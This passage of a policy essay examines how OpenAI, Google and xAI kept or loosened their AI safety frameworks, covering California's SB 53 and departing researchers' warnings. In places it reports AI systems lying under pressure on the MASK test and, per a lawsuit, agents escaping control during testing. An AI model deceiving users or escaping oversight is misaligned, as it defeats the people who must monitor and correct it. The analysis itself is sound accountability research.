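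Competition helps explain why OpenAI did not wait, but it explains less well why the tests were missing, since OpenAI had had most of a year to develop them. OpenAI volunteered in the system card that its monitoring was inadequate, which a company concerned only with appearances would not have done. This suggests that the framework was not merely publicity.

The February decision was a single exception, so it is too early to call it normalization, though it could become that if staff treated it as a precedent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for the first general-purpose model with High cybersecurity safeguards, followed in March, and the same question about autonomy has come up with each later model with that rating. OpenAI would be reasoning as NASA did about the O-rings if it kept answering that question with substitute tests and pointing to the last uneventful release.

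## Google and xAI: late safety reports and narrow readings

The cases so far come from only two companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed those commitments. Google came third, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI never signed, so the evidence on it has to come from its own documents.

### What the White House study measured

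The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the White House text. For example, the promise to guard unreleased model weights became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it did what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

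Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 86% |
| Research on social harms | 55% | 100% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 75% |
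| Internal and external attacks to find flaws | 35% | 67% |
| Work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% | 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 33% |

The two figures in the last row differ because Wang and colleagues give Palantir no points for weight security in their text but full marks in a table. The top row is a little misleading, since half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly earned those points automatically. The companies that did make them still averaged 84 percent.

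This ranking is weak evidence of decoupling, in which companies keep the promises that outsiders can see and neglect the rest. The scoring method would produce much the same ranking even if every company kept every promise, because only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero, while one that described a mediocre programme in a blog post could earn points. The low score for weight security therefore shows that outsiders can't check that promise, but it shows much less about how well companies protect their models.

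The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Westphal and Zajac found a similar difference between early and late adopters of incentive plans. However, some of the AI companies mostly do not build the kind of model the commitments cover, which could lower their scores for reasons unrelated to sincerity. The study also has no earlier scores, so it cannot show whether signing changed what any company did.

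### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

By the end of 2024, Google had earned six of the seven points for public reporting. Three months later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card (Google's name for a system card). It published the card about three weeks later, in mid-April 2025. Google said the first release was experimental, but the public could already use the model.

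The White House promise to publish reports set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept it. But outsiders need a safety report most when a model is new. Without one, they could not tell whether Google had finished its tests before the release or was still running them.

### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that uses extra computing time on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

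Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first releases the model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run "additional safety evaluations", which had shown that it could safely release the update. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days later and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think ran on this new model, which the timing makes plausible but does not prove.

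Google probably needed a new assessment whether Deep Think ran on a new model or the old one, because a new model would have been getting its first external release, and the old model's score on abstract puzzles would have risen by more than 50 percentage points. An increase that large is hard to call immaterial, since the clause refers to performance in general. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Deep Think uses more computing time than the ordinary model. Skill at abstract puzzles is also not dangerous in itself.

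It is less clear whether Google broke the clause. The framework requires an assessment in this situation, but the clause does not require Google to publish it, and the "additional safety evaluations" may have been that assessment. The spokesperson's first answer is weaker because it relied on a narrow reading of what counts as a new version, much as OpenAI had relied on a narrow reading of its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex a week earlier. It is also unclear why Google ran more evaluations if the old ones covered the update.

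Google has since updated this part of its policy in Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update introduced "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new model version has gained meaningful capabilities or performance. This gives staff a procedure for answering the Midas Project's question, though the change may be unrelated to Deep Think.

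### xAI's placeholder draft

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by the French summit in February 2025. On 10 February xAI (2025) produced an eight-page document marked "draft". It applied only to future models "not currently in development", and its numerical limits were placeholders with examples. The limit on dishonesty, for instance, was "<X% lying on MASK (e.g. <50%)", where MASK is a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

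xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months but took six. In the meantime, it launched Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reported in July that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but had given no details. The company published a card for Grok 4 in August, along with the full framework.

In that framework, xAI (2025) required that, before release, a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. xAI had turned the draft's example into a rule, and did not explain why a model that lied 49 percent of the time would be acceptable.

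The full version was also looser than the draft in one respect. In February xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate "only if" a model's scores were within the stated limits, but in August it wrote that it would "balance various factors" when deciding on a release. Both versions allowed for cases where the benefits of a release outweighed the risk found by a particular test.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the MASK limit

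MASK contains 1,000 questions. Testers first give the model an incentive to lie, for example by asking it to defend a product it has reason to think is faulty. They then ask about the same facts neutrally to find out what the model believes, and compare the answers. xAI reports the share of questions on which a model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so a higher figure is worse.

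On 26 August 2025, six days after the date on the framework, xAI published the results for a new programming model. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results did not "currently pose serious concerns". It did not mention the limit or argue that the benefits of the release outweighed the risk.

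This reason conflicts with another passage in the same card, where xAI said it ran most of its usual tests because people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot. If that possibility was a reason to run the test, xAI cannot easily dismiss the possibility when the model does badly.

Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with a coding model, because such models act on a user's behalf instead of only talking. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Both could be right, since a deceptive coding model might be dangerous even if MASK is a poor way to find one. The breach may therefore have done little harm, and keeping to the limit might have done little for the policy's goal. But xAI had chosen the test itself and had confirmed the limit less than a week before.

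The table gives the dishonesty rates from xAI's model cards.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9%, on a test with corrected grading |

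Gallagher says Grok 4.1 had an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, just below the threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 49 percent as the dishonesty rate, so the model was just within the limit. The next model after Grok Code Fast 1 was also Grok 4 Fast, not Grok 4.1, and it exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI noted the increase but again did not mention the limit.

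With Grok 4 Fast, xAI also departed from another part of its framework. In August it had written that it used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the deployed prompt contained no such instruction. Adding a few lines about honesty cut the dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 percent without. xAI advised developers who needed a truthful model to add the instruction themselves.

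Competition does not explain this omission well, because adding a few lines of text would have taken almost no effort and delayed nothing, though they might have made the model worse in some way that xAI did not mention. The lines would have brought the faster mode much closer to the limit, but still not within it. It looks as if nobody compared the model with the framework before the release.

### How the limit disappeared

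In December 2025 xAI rewrote the framework to comply with California's new law and kept the MASK limit unchanged, despite having exceeded it twice (xAI, 2025). Four months later the company released Grok 4.20 in two forms, one of which uses several copies of the model at once. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, 2026) includes a MASK score only for the single-model form. xAI explained that the test interferes with the instructions the copies receive. This is a reasonable technical obstacle, but xAI still released the multi-copy form without the measurement its limit depended on.

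In June 2026, xAI removed the limit without replacing it with another number (xAI, 2026). The new framework requires the company to use all the available evidence to judge whether risks are "acceptable". The company was trading as SpaceXAI by the next release, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, just before it would have needed to apply that standard to a new model. xAI's revision does not fit that pattern, since Grok 4.20 had scored well below 50 percent and Grok 4.5 scored 0.67 percent. xAI may have lost confidence in the test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains in a footnote that the corrected grading no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. That change is sensible, but it means the latest scores can't be compared with the older ones. But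 a numerical limit also makes a violation easy to prove, which matters more to a company once a law requires it to follow its own framework.

### Drift or weak adoption

A commitment can drift only if it once influenced what the company did, and Google's probably did. Google DeepMind (2024) announced its framework on 17 May, four days before the Seoul commitments, and pointed to recent research on testing for dangerous capabilities and forecasting when models would acquire them. People at Google were therefore already doing some of the work that the policy described. When the company published a card late, or relied on an older model's evaluations, it departed from an existing practice. These two incidents are weak evidence of a trend because they were almost a year apart. Google also did publish a card with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

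The most likely explanation for xAI's breach is that the limit had never become part of how the company decided on releases. The breach came six days after the framework, too soon for the commitment to weaken gradually or for the earlier exceptions that normalization of deviance requires. xAI also didn't reinterpret the limit, since it offered no reading of the text. The company had promised governments and other companies a framework, delivered it late, and adopted a number from its own placeholder. Westphal and Zajac's late adopters of incentive plans behaved similarly, although two AI companies are too few to confirm the pattern.

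xAI's August framework did not exempt models already in development, though its draft had. Such an exemption would have been reasonable, since Grok Code Fast 1 was probably nearly finished when the framework came out. But Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit a month later.

There is better evidence that some people at xAI meant the rule on biology and chemistry. xAI worked with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the research organization RAND and others to identify the steps in making a weapon at which a model's help would matter most, then built filters to block questions about those steps. xAI would not have needed to do this work if it had written the policy only to meet a deadline. In tests for Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions and none of those on chemistry, which is within the limit of 1 in 20. When testers added text designed to get around the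 filter, it missed 20 percent of the biology questions and 12 percent of the chemistry questions.

xAI's testers also seem to have reported their results honestly. They published the 71.9 percent figure, and in November 2025 they disclosed that earlier cards had given results for English questions only, when the test was supposed to cover several languages. But no public evidence suggests that the people who approved releases ever treated the MASK limit as a reason to hold a model back.

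## Symbolic compliance: from equal employment offices to AI transparency laws

xAI rewrote its safety framework in December 2025 because a California law, SB 53, was about to oblige large AI developers to publish such a document and follow it. A legal duty looks like the obvious remedy for promises that nobody can enforce. But Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied an earlier case in which companies helped to decide what obeying a law meant. After Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964, employers set up offices and procedures to show that they were complying. Over the following decades, courts came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

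### How employers helped to define discrimination

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal to discriminate against workers because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to work out what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a podcast guide to Edelman's research by Talking About Organizations. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman wrote that the law governed how employers made decisions more than the results of those decisions, and that the government enforced it weakly.

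Employers in this position could not know what would satisfy a judge, so many created structures that a judge would recognize. They opened equal employment offices that resembled small government agencies, wrote antidiscrimination rules that resembled statutes, or set up grievance procedures that resembled trials. The grievance procedures let workers complain inside the company instead of going to court.

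Edelman surveyed 346 U.S. organizations about when each had created equal employment structures, then estimated what made an organization more likely to create one at a given time. Organizations with closer ties to government tended to act sooner, and the structures later became a normal part of a well-run workplace. The survey measured when the structures appeared, not whether women and minority workers were better off, so it cannot show that they were ineffective. Edelman called them symbolic because they displayed attention to the law, and she left open how much they achieved.

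Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger studied grievance procedures further in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999). Personnel specialists had told employers in professional journals that a grievance procedure would protect them from lawsuits, though court decisions at the time gave little support for the claim. Employers took the advice, and once the procedures were common, judges began to give them weight. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker had unreasonably failed to use the help on offer. A complaints procedure was an obvious way to show such care.

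The specialists' advice became correct partly because so many employers followed it. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that organizations help shape the content of the laws that are supposed to regulate them.

Many of these specialists sincerely wanted fairer workplaces. Frank Dobbin's *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009) describes how they kept promoting equal-opportunity programmes in the 1980s, while the Reagan administration cut back enforcement, and began to present the programmes as good for business. Staff who cared only about lawsuits would have had less reason to continue. The specialists' careers also depended on employers needing their expertise, but self-interest and conviction led to the same advice, so they rarely had to choose between the two.

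### What judges did with the structures

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested whether judges had come to rely on these structures. The researchers coded a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, recording whether the judge mentioned a structure such as an anti-harassment policy, considered it relevant, and deferred to it. A judge deferred by inferring from the policy's existence that the employer was fair, without asking, for example, whether managers punished workers who used it.

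Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the workers suing had little clout and when the case depended on something a judge could not observe, such as an employer's intentions.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the structures uncritically. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, so hostility to civil rights is an unlikely explanation. These judges seem to have shared the specialists' belief that a company with good procedures was probably fair.

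The evidence that deference rose is stronger than the evidence that it caused employers to win. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its policies to support the decision. Most disputes also settle or never lead to a lawsuit, so written opinions are an unusual selection of cases.

### When offices and policies change practice

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly measured whether the share of white women, black women and black men in management changed after a workplace adopted a diversity programme, which Edelman's survey could not do. They combined the workforce reports that 708 private workplaces had filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted various programmes.

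Training managers to recognize their biases and grading them on diversity did the least. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Employers made the broadest gains when they made somebody responsible for progress, by appointing full-time staff, setting up a committee or writing a plan with goals. The other programmes also worked better in those workplaces. The comparison over time rules out fixed differences between workplaces as the explanation, but employers may have appointed responsible staff just when their leaders became more committed, which would exaggerate the effect.

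Edelman's own 1999 study with Stephen Petterson similarly found that equal employment offices did not increase diversity directly, but led employers to start recruitment programmes that did. In *Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015), Dobbin, Daniel Schrage and Kalev examined 816 workplaces over 30 years and found that grievance procedures, by contrast, could provoke resistance from managers and reduce diversity. Such reforms had better effects where a diversity manager or a federal regulator was monitoring the employer.

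So a structure created partly for appearances can change practice if someone has the job of making it work and someone else checks the results. AI companies have mostly assigned the job. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group. Checking the results is harder because AI safety has no equivalent of the workforce figures that employers send to the government.

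### What the AI laws require

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that covers, among other topics, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The company decides what the framework says about each topic. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

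Companies must also publish a report before deploying a powerful new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill in 2025. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law, including penalties against a company that fails to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The version legislators first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version follows California's much more closely. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show another way that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

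| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that sign the code also write a framework and give it to the European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
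| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Regulators can enforce it from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million penalty equals less than half an hour of revenue, while the largest European fine would be about $600 million. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale.

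The European code also requires signatories' frameworks to address at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, which signed the code, had removed persuasion from the tracked risks in its own policy three months before the code appeared. In California, the company can leave manipulation out of its framework if it does not consider manipulation a catastrophic risk, but in Europe it has promised to assess that risk.

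### A law that began inside the companies

SB 53 has all three features that Edelman identified. Its central terms leave room for interpretation, it regulates procedures more than results, and enforcement is weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company is following its framework, so it must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), published at Stanford, similarly concludes that companies have to disclose what they intend to do, but nobody has to verify that they did it.

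*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators weakened their bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the changes, which include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and making some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Another change exempted false or misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. This exemption protects sincere staff who turn out to be wrong, but it also makes misleading statements harder to punish.

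AI companies wrote their frameworks before legislators turned the practice into law, whereas in Edelman's case employers filled in the meaning of a civil rights law that Congress had already passed. The legal endogeneity was planned, since METR and Karnofsky wanted the policies to become law when they promoted them in 2023, but they got only part of what they hoped for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the modest bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law, while the strictest failed.

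In the final stage of Edelman's process, judges treat the structure as proof of compliance. This has not happened in AI, where no court is known to have ruled that a company was careful because it had a safety framework.

### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices it already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. But rather than use that policy as its legal framework, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its new duties in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

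The compliance framework is broader than the voluntary policy in some respects. According to Anthropic, it covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also describes how the company sorts models into tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Williams and Freund note that the voluntary policy has omitted cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons since February 2026.

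Gallagher argues that the compliance framework contains tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises are therefore in a separate document that the state cannot enforce as a framework, while the document it can enforce leaves almost everything to the company's discretion. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

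Anthropic says it wrote a separate legal document to keep its voluntary policy focused on the most important measures against catastrophic risk, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". This makes sense for a company that has to satisfy several governments with different definitions and deadlines, but it doesn't explain why the legal document promised so little. Anthropic could have kept the subjects separate and still copied its firmest commitments, such as the ASL-3 safeguards, into the legal document.

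The timing suggests another reason for the separate document. In December 2025 the voluntary policy still contained the pause commitment. If Anthropic had filed that policy as its legal framework, ignoring the pause would have violated state law from 1 January. The separate document spared Anthropic about eight weeks of legal exposure, until it dropped the commitment on 24 February. A competent lawyer would have made this calculation, but no public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic did.

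SB 53 partly covers the voluntary policy, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. The attorney general could act if Anthropic claimed to be following the policy when it knew it was not, but probably could not if Anthropic merely rewrote a promise in it.

### Whether a duty to keep promises discourages them

Before SB 53, an ambitious promise earned a company goodwill, and breaking it risked embarrassment. Now a company that breaks a promise in the framework the law requires also risks a fine, an investigation and a public finding that it broke the law. The law offers no reward for promising more than a competitor, so a cautious company should put into its framework only what it is sure it can do.

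Anthropic's compliance framework fits this prediction. OpenAI instead kept its detailed Preparedness Framework and was the first to face trouble. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, Nolan reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Lawyers at other companies could easily conclude that a vaguer document is safer.

xAI's behaviour is harder to fit. It removed its numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026, as the prediction would suggest. But it had kept the limit when it rewrote the framework for SB 53 in December, after exceeding it twice, and a company worried about legal liability would have removed it then. The size of the fine is also too small to alter a large company's plans. If the law does make companies promise less, the likelier reason is that they fear an official finding against them.

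SB 53 also cannot explain why Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy. Karnofsky began pushing for a new version in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the bill. Anthropic had other motives for that change, though the law may have shaped what the company put in the second document.

Some supporters of the law think its open-endedness is a strength. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that the people who build it should take the lead. Gallagher summarizes and partly accepts this argument. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because detailed rules cannot keep up.

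Anthropic's history supports Ball on technical standards. If a legislature had written the company's sixfold safety margin into law in 2023, the rule would have been out of date by late 2024, when Anthropic dropped the margin. But his argument is much weaker against requirements for outside checking. A rule requiring an independent assessor to check whether a company ran the tests it promised would not become obsolete when the tests changed.

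Gallagher also objects that checking is of little use if the standard is empty, and points to financial accounting for a solution. In the United States, an independent body of experts writes the accounting rules that auditors hold companies to, and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments would set the outcomes they want and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. AI has no such institution yet, and AI researchers have had far less time to agree on how to measure danger than accountants had to agree on how to measure profit.

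*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, takes a middle position. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Under this approach, companies design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies check what the companies report. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen the organizations that could do the checking. Until it does, the state can verify little of what companies disclose and must mostly take it on trust.

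### Enforcement so far

The law's first large test was the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The 2025 amendments probably explain why, since a loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

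California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, he relied on older, more general laws. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights shared by a whole community. Because the Unfair Competition Law also covers violations of other statutes, the case could still involve SB 53.

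Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

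He is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message to a customer as a separate violation. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so counting that way could produce a far larger penalty than any SB 53 allows.

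SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but under the older Unfair Competition Law a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker intended. OpenAI's staff may therefore have exposed the company to a penalty even if they believed every assurance they gave about testing.

Companies take a similar risk when they publish candid warnings. In the same month, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the defendants' warnings at length, including a passage from Anthropic's securities filing about harm too great for the insurance industry to cover. If such suits succeed, companies will have a reason to publish fewer warnings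 as well as fewer promises.

OpenAI's public reply to Bonta resembles the defence that employers learned to use. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major developer has found. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. These may be real improvements, but to find out, a judge would have to ask whether the framework catches such agents in practice. Edelman and her colleagues found that judges were increasingly failing to ask this kind of question of employers.

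## Resignations: what departing staff report and what it proves

Employees can see far more of how a company applies its safety policy than judges or regulators can, and some describe it when they resign. In 2026 researchers left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with public warnings. Some complained that the pace of work left no room for care, and others that the companies' precautions were too weak for the risk. Very few said that their employer had broken a particular commitment, and only that complaint is direct evidence of drift.

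### Exit, voice and loyalty

When an organization gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave, or they can complain or press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their complaints time to work. Managers also listen more closely to someone who might leave.

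Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The most demanding customers switched to lorries and stopped complaining, while public money protected the managers from the lost revenue. Similarly, an AI company whose most worried researchers resign loses the people most likely to object to the next exception. Tilcsik's study of a budget agency shows how much can depend on which staff remain.

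OpenAI in 2024 looks like a case of concerned staff leaving and internal objections weakening as a result. Former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by that August, and he told Fortune that nobody had coordinated the departures. One departure could also prompt another. According to Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*, Rosie Campbell decided to leave after her close colleague Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI dissolved his team. These accounts show that concerned people left, but nobody has measured whether those who remained objected less.

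### Too little time for care

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch, with too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

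Robinson also criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its protections in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that they are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

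Few people could know better than Robinson how OpenAI prepared its safety reports. But the passages quoted in the press criticize the company's speed and method, and do not accuse it of publishing false results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum time for testing, so the company could rush every launch and still comply. If Robinson is right, OpenAI's conduct is closer to means-ends decoupling than to a breach. To call it drift, we would also need evidence that OpenAI used to take more care. The reported cuts in testing time suggest that it did, but Robinson's complaint about iterative deployment concerns how the company has always worked.

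Mrinank Sharma was less specific when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. In his published letter to colleagues, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no decision, policy or release. The letter's best-known line, "the world is in peril", refers to a whole series of connected crises.

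Sharma's last day came 15 days before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and many staff had been able to read early discussions of that change for a year. The letter mentions neither the policy nor the pause, so it doesn't show that the departure and the change were connected. In it, Sharma also praises Anthropic's "willingness to make difficult decisions" and describes helping to develop and deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. The letter is good evidence that a well-placed employee felt a conflict between values and pressure, but it contains no accusation specific enough for Anthropic to confirm or deny.

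### Precautions too weak for the risk

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticized the two companies for different reasons. He thought that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

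In an interview the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as fearing that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on.

His complaint is therefore about what Anthropic has chosen to do, and it would stand even if the company had kept every promise in its policy. He denied having seen safety compromised, which is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, since he had every opportunity to say otherwise. But it is weak evidence, because he had been there for only four months. According to Huamani (2026), Anthropic said it had begun to put safety ahead of speed where they conflicted. This general statement of policy did not answer Coxon's argument that the race itself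 was irresponsible.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post, which prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly through luck. He wants companies to write safety frameworks that meet minimum standards, and outsiders to check whether the companies follow them. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned around the same time. In *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Chughtai feared AI was advancing faster than research on controlling it, while Engels thought advanced systems could do serious harm within five years.

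Coxon and Benton both give competition as their main explanation. This supports the view that companies loosen their commitments because of rivals, although neither man traced a particular policy change to the general pressure he described. We can learn little from their accounts about decoupling or normalization, which would show up in how companies handle particular rules.

### A broken promise about weapons

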